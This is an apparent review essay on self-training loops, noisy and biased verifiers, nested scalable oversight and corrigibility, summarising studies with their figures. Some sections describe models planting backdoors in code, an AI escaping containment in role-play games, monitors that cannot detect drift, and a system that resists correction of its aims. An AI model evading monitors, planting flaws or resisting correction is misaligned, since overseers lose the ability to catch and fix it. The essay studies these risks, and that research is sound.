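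The model scored 75.6% with three votes per item, known verdicts and a mild penalty. Adding its own recent responses raised this to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%. A stronger penalty led to a lower score, probably because it also made the grader less likely to approve good work.

These runs lasted only 100 steps, so the remedy might not prevent collapse over longer training. It also uses known verdicts as outside evidence, so the model is no longer learning only from its own judgement. In the same study, separate, stronger graders raised the score to between 84% and 85% after 500 steps.

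### How close can a closed loop get to training on true labels?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

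Google's Gemma 3 models wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. They then trained to prefer solutions they had mostly accepted to ones they had mostly rejected. In a second version, a model criticised and revised its solutions, and trained to prefer a revision it accepted to the attempt it had rejected. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with true verdicts. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and took tests with up to eight:

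| Model size | Before training | Self-judged | Self-judged with revision | True verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The self-judged column shows results for the best of four settings for how strongly the votes had to agree. With the other three settings, the smallest model got worse. When the largest model revised its solutions, it did almost as well as it did when trained on true verdicts, so the quality of the starting model matters, at least on puzzles of this kind.

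Further rounds helped less and less. The middle model went from 40.7% after one round to 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Moving on to puzzles with four or five people in the second round worked slightly better, at 44.8%.

Qi and colleagues also counted how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. This rate hardly changed, even though single attempts became more accurate, which suggests that training mostly made the models favour solutions they could already find. If this went too far, it would erase right answers as well. In the example with two answers, 32 attempts would include the right one 71% of the time after three rounds but about 5% of the time after four.

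The gains were smaller when the training material was open-ended. The researchers trained the middle model on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and science questions, many without answers a program could check. It gained 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.2 on the puzzles. They suspect that the model couldn't tell flawed but plausible reasoning from sound reasoning, although the change in training questions could also explain the difference.

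True verdicts helped most when they came last. The middle model scored 53.3% after a self-judged round on the easiest puzzles and then a round with true verdicts on harder ones, the same as after two rounds with true verdicts. When the order was reversed, it scored 46.6% after the round with true verdicts and between 45.4% and 48.0% after the self-judged round that followed. On these puzzles, a self-judged first round prepared the model to learn from true verdicts as well as a first round with true verdicts did, but a self-judged round added little when it came second.

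## How good must the outside check be?

Qi and colleagues could supply true verdicts because each of their puzzles has one solution, which a program can find. Few tasks offer a check that reliable. Software tests miss bugs and tired reviewers skim, so most loops will have to rely on a verifier that is sometimes wrong. Even a loop whose verdicts are always true can go wrong, and the arithmetic is simplest in that case.

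### Loops with a true signal

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned Go from random play, without human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During a game, a search uses the network to explore many continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The network then trains to predict both the search's choices and the actual winner, and the improved network guides the next search. Researchers call this pattern expert iteration, because a fast apprentice (the network) learns to imitate a slow expert (the search) that keeps improving on it.

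Training on who won each game lets the loop correct itself in a way that iterated amplification can't. Suppose the network estimates that a certain kind of position wins 70% of the time when it actually wins 40%. The search will steer towards such positions, the program will lose more of those games than it predicted, and training on the results will lower the estimate. The estimate would stay at 70% in the chain of networks that Yudkowsky described, because that chain never scores a game.

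However, a true signal doesn't always keep errors small enough. Value iteration is a standard method for choosing actions whose effects unfold over many steps. It estimates the value of each state, which is the total future reward the state leads to. Rewards at each further step count γ (gamma) times as much as those at the step before. In every round, the new estimate for a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the old estimate for the state that follows. The rewards are true, but the rest of each new estimate comes from the loop's previous output.

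Suppose a neural network stores the values and adds an error of up to ε to each state in every round. If the old estimates are off by at most *d*, the new ones are off by at most γ*d* + ε. This is the straight-line map with λ = γ and δ = ε, so the error in the values settles at ε/(1−γ) or less. An agent that picks whatever action looks best under values that are off by *d* can then lose up to 2γ*d*/(1−γ) of the reward that the best policy would earn. Putting the two together, its eventual loss is at most

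*2γε / (1−γ)²*

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave this bound in their 1996 textbook *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 when γ is 0.9 and 198 when γ is 0.99.

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. So with γ at 0.9, the agent can lose at most 18% of the largest possible total. With γ at 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 198 when the largest possible total is 100, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee 18% again, the network's error per round would have to be about eleven times smaller. The further ahead the agent has to look, the larger the bound becomes relative to the largest possible total. This is a worst case, and real programs often do much better, but a proof that error stays bounded is of little use until somebody compares the bound with that total.

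### A threshold for noisy verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how unreliable a verifier can be before training on its verdicts makes a model worse. Their answer uses the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that it accepts. What matters is the difference between them:

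*J = TPR − FPR*

A simple version of the argument uses only filtering. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.3. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 7 right ones and 36 wrong ones, so 16% of the accepted answers are right, up from 10%. A new model that reproduces the accepted answers will also be right 16% of the time. Each further round multiplies the odds of a right answer by TPR/FPR, here 1.75, so accuracy rises to 25%, 37%, 51%, 65% and 76%. If the verifier accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, accuracy would instead fall towards zero.

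Rad and colleagues derive the threshold for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation σ, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. On average, a right answer earns *J* more than a wrong one. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer and η (eta) is the step size, then in the simplest case

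*rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p² (1−p)²*

Everything on the right except *J* is positive for *p* between 0 and 1, so from any starting point in between, *p* falls towards 0 if *J* is above zero and rises towards 1 if *J* is below zero. If *J* is exactly zero, *p* doesn't move systematically. The starting accuracy doesn't affect where the loop ends up, provided the model sometimes gives a right answer. If it never does, training has nothing to reinforce. In the formula, *p* also changes slowly near 0 and 1, where there are few contrasts between right and wrong answers to learn from.

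To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that solved 12.8% of a set of programming problems. They judged its programs with software tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
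| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts. A *J* of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, although cut-off answers may have contributed. A failing model may write longer answers, and the training software gives a score of zero to any answer it cuts off, which adds false rejections and lowers *J* further.

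The theory also predicts that when *J* is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning. Halving *J* should roughly double the number of training steps, but every loop with a positive *J* should eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with large gaps remaining. Many developers penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and Rad and colleagues show that such a penalty makes the loop settle short of 0 or 1.

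### An average that hides a reversal

The researchers flipped verdicts at the same rates on every problem, but real verifiers are better at some questions than others. The equation applies to one question at a time, so the relevant value of *J* is the one for that question.

Suppose nine in ten transit questions are ordinary, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers to them and 20% of wrong ones. The rest are about river tunnels, where the verifier is biased toward confident forecasts and accepts 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. *J* is 0.7 on ordinary questions and −0.5 on tunnel questions. Measuring *J* over all questions would give 0.58, which looks good.

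If the model starts at 60% accuracy on both types, three rounds of filtering give:

| Round | Ordinary questions | Tunnel questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 87% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 97% | 17% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises every round while the model gets worse at questions about tunnels. In a real network, learning on one type of question also affects the others, which could reduce that decline or spread it to other types. Rad and colleagues' experiments don't test this case.

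*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two other results that fit the distinction between random and systematic mistakes. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of verdicts at random reduced a model's performance by at most two percentage points, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic verification errors can make training collapse.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

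Of two verifiers with the same *J*, one may accept more bad answers and the other may reject more good ones. Zhou and colleagues compared these two kinds of error on introductory programming problems. A small model wrote solutions, the researchers selected a fixed number of them, and the model trained on these and some known good solutions. The researchers varied the verifier's precision, the share of selected solutions that were correct.

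The gain in accuracy on new problems was almost exactly proportional to precision, the share of solutions that were correct. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions were correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were. In a separate comparison, replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Discarding three quarters of the available correct solutions caused no measurable loss, because enough remained to fill the quota. A filter can therefore be very strict if the model can keep writing answers.

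Sampling more solutions helps only if the filter is good. When Zhou and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem instead of 8, accuracy rose by 1.6 points with a filter that required solutions to pass every test. With a filter that accepted solutions passing only some tests, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

The proportional rule doesn't quite agree with the simple filtering argument. Training on a selection with no correct solutions should have made the model much worse, but its accuracy barely changed. The known good solutions in the training set may have prevented a larger drop, and this was only one round. The model did become about three percentage points less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts.

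In reinforcement learning, rejecting good answers is no longer harmless, because the model learns to avoid them. Zhou and colleagues also ran GRPO with a check that rejected a quarter of right answers, and with one that accepted a quarter of wrong answers. Both checks had the same *J*. With true verdicts, almost half of the groups of answers provided no training signal, since every answer in the group got the same reward. Wrongly rejecting right answers cut that share to 14%, but much of the extra training pushed the model away from correct programs. The model's answers during this training were right 61% of the time, compared with 70% under true verdicts.

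On new problems, the model trained with wrong rejections scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with wrong acceptances, but the difference was within the noise. Rad and colleagues found the opposite order at a *J* of 0.3. The sign of *J* may be a reasonable guide to the direction of training's effect, but two verifiers with the same *J* can produce quite different results.

A check can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model write complete video games and kept those that launched without errors. After three rounds, the share that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on kinds of game the model had never trained on. The share that both launched and did what the brief asked, according to a separate judge model, rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The loop improved the games, but the property it checked improved more than the one people wanted.

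### The model inherits the verifier's bias

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier whose errors are all in the same direction. The paper's model is linear regression, which estimates how strongly an outcome depends on several inputs. The first estimate comes from real data. In each later round, the current estimate generates artificial data, the verifier discards points that don't fit its assumption about the true answer, and the rest produce a new estimate. The assumption is that the true answer lies within a certain distance of a central value. This is correct, but the true answer is usually not at the centre.

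Suppose a new station attracts 10,000 riders a day, and the verifier accepts any forecast between 8,000 and 14,000, a range centered on 11,000. If a model's forecasts scatter around 8,000, the verifier will reject about half of them, nearly all for being too low. The remaining forecasts average more than 8,000, so training on them raises the model's average forecast. When that average reaches 10,000, the verifier still rejects more low forecasts than high ones, because 10,000 is closer to 8,000 than to 14,000. Training therefore pushes the average past the true figure until it reaches 11,000, where the verifier rejects low and high forecasts equally often.

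If the true value is 10,000 and each round halves the distance between the forecast and the verifier's central value of 11,000, the forecasts go from 8,000 to 9,500, 10,250, 10,625 and 10,813. The error falls from 2,000 to 250 over the first two rounds, then climbs towards 1,000, so someone who stopped after the second round would see only the improvement and conclude that the process had worked very well.

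Yi and colleagues prove that this happens in general. There is a number ρ (rho) below 1 such that each round multiplies the expected distance from the verifier's central value by at most ρ, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the amount of data keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. The result depends on the bias, the distance between the verifier's central value and the truth:

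- With no bias, the estimate converges to the truth.
- With a small bias, the estimate improves at first because filtering removes random scatter, then levels off or gets worse.
- With a large bias, the estimate ends up worse than it started.

In the long run the model's error equals the verifier's bias, so running the loop to the end helps only if that bias is smaller than the error in the first estimate. This is much stricter than requiring a positive *J*. The verifier makes random mistakes in Rad and colleagues' work and systematic ones in Yi and colleagues'.

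Simulations agreed with the theory. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's central value, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter. Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on only 500 real handwritten digits. A second network picked the 10% of generated digits that looked most real, and the generator trained on those for 40 rounds. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits.

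The verifier in that result was trained on the 60,000 real digits. The generator learned about those digits through the verifier's accept-or-reject decisions instead of training on them directly, so the gain came from outside evidence. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones, quality levelled off early or got worse.

A third experiment used a small language model that summarised news articles. Without filtering, its scores stayed about the same over 15 rounds, and with filtering they rose and then levelled off. The filter compared each summary with one written by a person, so the experiment shows the value of a good check but doesn't test the effect of a biased one.

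### Errors the verifier never catches

In the image experiment, the verifier stayed fixed and researchers could measure its bias against real digits. A working system usually has no such reference, and its operators judge progress by the verifier's verdicts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied one such system, designed to save money. A cheap model, the student, answers every question, and a more capable model, the verifier, checks the answers without knowing the correct ones. When the verifier rejects an answer, a stronger model replaces it, and the student trains on the replacements.

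The blind spot, β (beta), is the share of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so it is the same quantity as FPR. Suppose the student is wrong 40% of the time and β is 30%. The verifier catches 28 of every 40 mistakes and accepts the other 12. Training can correct the 28, but the 12 never enter the training set as mistakes. If training leaves them untouched, the student's error falls from 40% to 12% and stays there. In general the floor is

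*starting error × starting β*

If the verifier accepts all right answers, *J* starts at 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. After training, every remaining mistake is one that the verifier accepts, so β is 100% and *J* is zero. A verifier that works well on an untrained model may therefore be unable to improve the trained one any further. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the verifier's error rates to change over time, but their experiments kept them fixed.

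Rajput and colleagues measured β on school mathematics problems with known answers. With the same verifier, β rose from 12% for the smallest student to 55% for one with 28 times as many parameters. Better students make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot. On harder problems, stronger verifiers cut β from 42% to between 5% and 9%. One did so by rejecting 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which cancels much of the benefit.

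The loop never got far enough to show the predicted floor on real models, because training made the students worse with every teacher the researchers tried. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the error rate in the delivered answers was about 3% in every round according to the verifier, but the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run, so the round-by-round figures might differ in another, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

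To observe a working loop, Rajput and colleagues built an artificial classification task in which the verifier accepts every answer for inputs in one region. The error in delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% and stayed there, while the error measured by the verifier was under 5%. The formula predicted a floor of 33%, so learning from the mistakes the verifier caught had also corrected some that it missed. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, the error settled higher, at 30%.

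Four verifiers with different blind spots lowered the floor from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth lowered it only to 22%, because many of those checks went to answers the verifier already judged correctly. Random checks are better for measuring errors than for fixing them. In the 7-billion-parameter run, checking 100 delivered answers would have found at least 14 mistakes on average, while the verifier's judgments implied about 3.

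### Better verifiers

Checking more than the final answer can shrink a blind spot. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a small model on its own solutions to school mathematics problems for five rounds. Some of these solutions reach the right answer despite a mistake, such as writing that 9 × 5 is 50 but then using 45 in the next step. Zhang's filter required a correct final answer and also recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without reason, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people.

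The model started at 80.5% accuracy and fell to 73.2% with no filter. With a filter that checked only the answer, accuracy peaked at 86.6% in the third round and slipped to 85.8% by the fifth. With the stricter filter, accuracy was still improving in the last round, when it reached 91.0%.

The stricter filter discarded about a third of the solutions with correct answers. Some of those were probably sound, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that losing them does little harm. The filter still accepts solutions in which up to one in five calculations is wrong. A solution also passes the arithmetic check automatically if the program can't parse its arithmetic, so with more rounds the model might drift towards such solutions. Both filters relied on known answers.

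In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train the verifier. A model that can't find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it when given a correct solution for comparison. So they show one copy of the model the correct solution, have it criticise an attempt, and train a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing the solution.

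One test used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, the model solved 20.6% of them with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with a trained one. With a trained verifier half the size, it solved 26.4%. On science questions that the model had never solved in the selection tests, it solved 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. The untrained verifier had approved more and more of the solutions while their accuracy did not improve. When the two verifiers accepted solutions at the same rate, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct.

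Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier's criticism to train the model that writes the solutions, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its first attempts improved from 23.7% to 31.2%, although ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Replacing the trained verifier with the model's own untrained criticism still gave 29.8%, so most of the gain required true answers for the reward but not reference solutions.

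A small verifier learned to help a larger model, which is encouraging for bootstrapped oversight. But reference solutions exist only for problems that somebody has solved. On a task beyond human scale, the verifier would have to apply what it learned on easier problems, and its blind spots there would be as hard to measure as the model's.

### What a record can't settle

Even an ideal verifier can use only the information it receives. Li and colleagues use this limit to prove that a system's records can't always reveal drift. They consider a monitor with access to the entire internal record, including the system's inputs, intermediate steps and outputs.

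In their example, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. In one run the alias leads to service A, and in another it leads to service B, which responds in exactly the same way. The two runs produce identical records, but only the first updates service A. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

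The proof is short and holds for any monitor, however intelligent, but it depends on the premise that two such runs are possible. Li and colleagues say this has to be established for each system. For example, if the agent received an authenticated identifier for the service, the records would differ and a program could check them.

A monitor can still be right most of the time, even though the result rules out one that is always right. If the alias leads to the correct service in 999 deployments out of 1,000, a monitor that never reports drift is right 99.9% of the time. Someone has to check where the aliases actually lead to get that figure, because it can't be worked out from the record.

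Li and colleagues add a second limit. No algorithm can examine the description of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can answer in general. Many practical checks are still possible, since people can restrict the kinds of program they use or check a fixed number of steps.

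Neither proof shows that the missing information has to come from a person, since an identifier is enough in the alias example. The paper's broader claim, that human judgement can't be eliminated, rests on the premise that people or institutions have the authority to set the goals. That premise may well be right, but it concerns who is entitled to decide, which the proofs don't address.

How much the first result limits a training loop depends on the question. The moves of a finished Go game, together with the rules, determine who won, so identical records can't have different winners. But if two cities used the same loop to forecast whether a river tunnel would open on time, they could get the same forecasts, criticism and level of agreement between copies, and the tunnel could still open on time in one city and three years late in the other.

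## Can a chain of overseers, each checking a stronger system, hold?

Rajput and colleagues found that a verifier tends to miss more mistakes as the model it checks gets better. Nested oversight is meant to keep the gap in capability small by having a trusted system check a model that is only slightly more capable. If the model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of a somewhat stronger model, and so on, until the chain reaches a system that the first overseer could not have judged.

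Adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the system it checks, but every step has to succeed. Suppose one check across the whole gap succeeds 30% of the time. If a check across half the gap succeeds 60% of the time, two in a row succeed 36% of the time, so the extra step helps. If a check across half the gap succeeds only 50% of the time, two in a row succeed 25% of the time, so a single step is better.

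### How many steps are best?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out this trade-off with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Each model gets one rating for how well it oversees and another for how well it evades oversight. If the overseen model's rating is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))*

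Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer that is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven.

A third rating measures general ability. The researchers took it from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They assume that skill at a particular task stays flat until a model is capable enough to attempt it, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once nobody can do the task any better.

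In the simplest case, every point of general ability adds one point to both oversight and evasion. Let *A* be the overseer's head start, the number of points by which it leads an overseen model of equal general ability. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of Δ points, the overseen model is ahead by Δ/*n* − *A* at each step, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

*(1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))^(−n)*

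For a total gap of 500 points, this gives:

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 200 | Head start of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13.5% | 77.8% |

Splitting the capability gap between the first overseer and the final system into a few smaller steps helps if each overseer has a head start over the system it checks, and otherwise makes the chain more likely to fail. Even with a head start and a tiny gap, an overseer has some chance of losing at each step, so beyond a certain length every extra step makes the chain less likely to hold.

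A large head start makes a long chain worthwhile. Let *f* be the small chance that an overseer fails against a model of equal ability. Each step then fails with probability of about *f* × 10^(Δ/400*n*), and the chain fails about *n* times as often as one step. That total is smallest when

*n = Δ ln 10 / 400*

or about one step for every 174 points. With a head start of 1,000 points and a gap of 1,500, a single step succeeds 5% of the time and a chain of nine steps succeeds 93% of the time. The best chain's failure rate grows roughly in proportion to the gap, whereas the odds that a single check fails grow exponentially.

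Whether the chain holds depends on whether oversight keeps its head start over evasion at every step. If evasion improves faster with general ability than oversight does, the head start shrinks at each step and evasion eventually overtakes oversight.

### Success rates in four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games against one another, with one side overseeing and the other trying to get past it. They fitted straight lines to the results and calculated how well the best chain would do across a gap of 400 general points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about ten times as often as the weaker model's.

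| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | Just under 52% |
| Mafia | Five players try to identify a sixth, who is secretly hostile | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model planted in a program | Overseers barely improve, overseen models improve a lot | About 10% |
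| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated story | Overseers improve, overseen models hardly change | Just under 10% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. The paper compares oversight with other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, where US rules require the chance of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Even in the game with the best results of the four, the chain fails about half the time, far more often than such a standard would allow. Even a small failure rate adds up if people have to run the chain regularly. With a 1% chance of an irreversible failure per run, the chance of avoiding one falls to about half after 69 runs.

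The individual figures are rough because the models in the study covered a range of only 274 general points, so the rates at 400 extend the fitted lines beyond the data. In single debates, 52% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

In Backdoor Code, the overseer also won whenever the other model failed to produce a working flaw, which happened often. More capable models produced working flaws more often, but a given overseer was no more likely to miss them. Part of the overseer's success therefore came from the other model's failures, and that part would disappear against a stronger model.

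Wargames is even harder to interpret, because a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The researchers note that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and they think it is too early to draw conclusions from the high escape rates.

The best number of steps rose with the gap in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best for larger gaps, because the overseen model's skill climbs faster than the overseer's.

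These calculations assume that neither side's skill levels off, but both sides' skill did in a simple test game. Two players took turns counting towards 21, each saying up to four numbers at a time, and whoever said "21" won. Once models could work out the winning strategy, which lets the first player always win, further ability made no difference. If skill at a real oversight task levels off at a point that favours the overseen model, a smarter overseer won't help.

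### What the multiplication leaves out

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. In the two-step chain with a head start of 200 points, each step succeeds 43% of the time. The whole chain succeeds 18% of the time if the steps are independent, and 43% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Models often make the same mistakes, so the true figure could be well above 18%. But when every overseer has the same blind spot, the chain fails on those cases no matter how people divide the gap.

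The formula also allows no recovery from a failed step. Suppose people notice half of all failures in time and repeat the step, with a fresh chance of success each time. Each step then eventually succeeds 60% of the time, and the two-step chain succeeds 36% of the time, twice as often as before. The success rate of a single step across the whole gap rises from 15% to 26%. However, the overseer has already missed the failure, so people need outside evidence to notice it, and some failures can't be undone.

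A larger problem is that winning these games doesn't give the overseer a trustworthy model to use in the next step. In all four games, the overseen side was playing against the overseer. Catching a hostile model prevents some harm, but somebody would still have to retrain or replace it, then establish that the new model is trustworthy and hasn't merely avoided getting caught. The games don't measure how often that works.

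The overseen models were also hostile only because they were instructed to be. The researchers note that models trained to deceive might do it better, so the oversight success rates could be too high. Burns and colleagues did run a complete chain, passing supervision through intermediate model sizes, and errors didn't cancel the gains. However, no model in that chain was trying to fool its teacher.

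### Is it easier to judge a critique than to write one?

A person could let a strong model criticise its own answers and then judge the criticism, instead of relying on a chain of trusted models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. A manager relies on the same idea when she reviews her staff's assessments without redoing their work.

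In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of exam. Some answered the questions directly. At the first level of critique, others compared two of those answers and gave their own. At the second level, people saw two answers and two critiques of them.

Accuracy rose at each level. It went from 66% to 83% and then 91% on school mathematics, and from 49% to 58% and then 61% on English reading. The time per question stayed about the same or fell, and people grew more confident. The researchers tried a third level on these two subjects, and accuracy reached 94% in mathematics and 67% in reading.

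But someone at the second level draws on the work of four other people, so part of the gain comes from extra labour. To account for this, Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among people at the lower levels, using about the same total effort. The highest level of critique beat the best of these votes by 0 to 4 percentage points. Each question is worth about 1.6 points, so the advantage was at most two or three questions.

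The second experiment is closer to real oversight. The same people judged answers and critiques by two Qwen2.5 models, on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the people did. With the smaller model on mathematics, people working alone scored 44% and the model scored 46%. People who compared two of the model's answers scored 53%, and those who also saw its critiques scored 56%.

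Across both models and both subjects, people did better than the material they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. Their accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four set-ups, which counts against the idea that each level is easier than the last. The researchers didn't report a vote with equal effort here, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the critiques.

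When models did all the judging, critiques often did not improve on the first answers. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B usually got wrong, its critiques reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both earlier answers were right, 55.5% when one was right, and 1.1% when neither was. Picking one of the two answers at random would score 100%, 50% and 0%. By the third level, the model's score with one right answer had fallen to 52.3%.

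This model's critiques added very little, and they left uncorrected nearly every mistake that both first answers contained. The model is fairly small and dates from 2024, and a stronger one may be a better critic. But an overseer who relies on such critiques needs to know how often they correct an error that both answers share, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### Overseers who expect the model to be right

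People who oversee a capable model usually know that it is capable, and this can affect their judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then measured how well they could tell when it was correct.

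In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's choice was right on three of the four. People gave a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's choice every time.

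People were somewhat critical of the model's answers. The odds they gave to its choice rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. People still answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's choice was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, people had gotten the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from its responses. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

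Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better than the others when the model's choice was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

The results imply that people accepted about 82% of the model's right choices and 62% of its wrong ones. In Rad and colleagues' terms, *J* is about 0.2, so these verdicts carry some information even though people would have scored higher by deferring to the model. If a loop kept only the choices people accepted, about 80% of them would be right, up from 75%. But people's mistakes may be systematic, in which case *J* could be negative on some kinds of question.

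The same habits would be much less useful with a better model. If a model were right 99% of the time and people still accepted 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, only about one in fifty rejected answers would be wrong. Anyone acting on a rejection would first need another way to check it.

More time and access to the internet didn't solve the problem. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by the same model. People with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

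A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many of them succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, and in nested oversight every model is meant to be more capable than its overseer.

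## Does a nearly aligned system correct its own flaws?

Overseers would have far fewer flaws to find on their own if the model they supervise helped them. Christiano's optimism about iterated amplification depends partly on this help, because he thinks errors in a system's aims can shrink from one round to the next if the system is disposed to help people find and fix them.

### A ravine instead of a balance beam

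In 2017, Christiano compared two kinds of AI system that both slightly misunderstand what people want. The first pursues its own idea of what is good for people, and accepts correction only as long as that serves the idea. Because the idea is slightly wrong, the system has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct that idea. It will also try to pass the idea on to its successor, so the error persists or grows.

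The other system is corrigible, meaning it is disposed to help the people responsible for it find and correct its flaws. It may understand their preferences no better, but it knows they would want it to. If it wrongly believes that a city cares only about fast trains, it will ask the planners, and it will try to build a successor that makes fewer such mistakes. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so developers only have to get close enough. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

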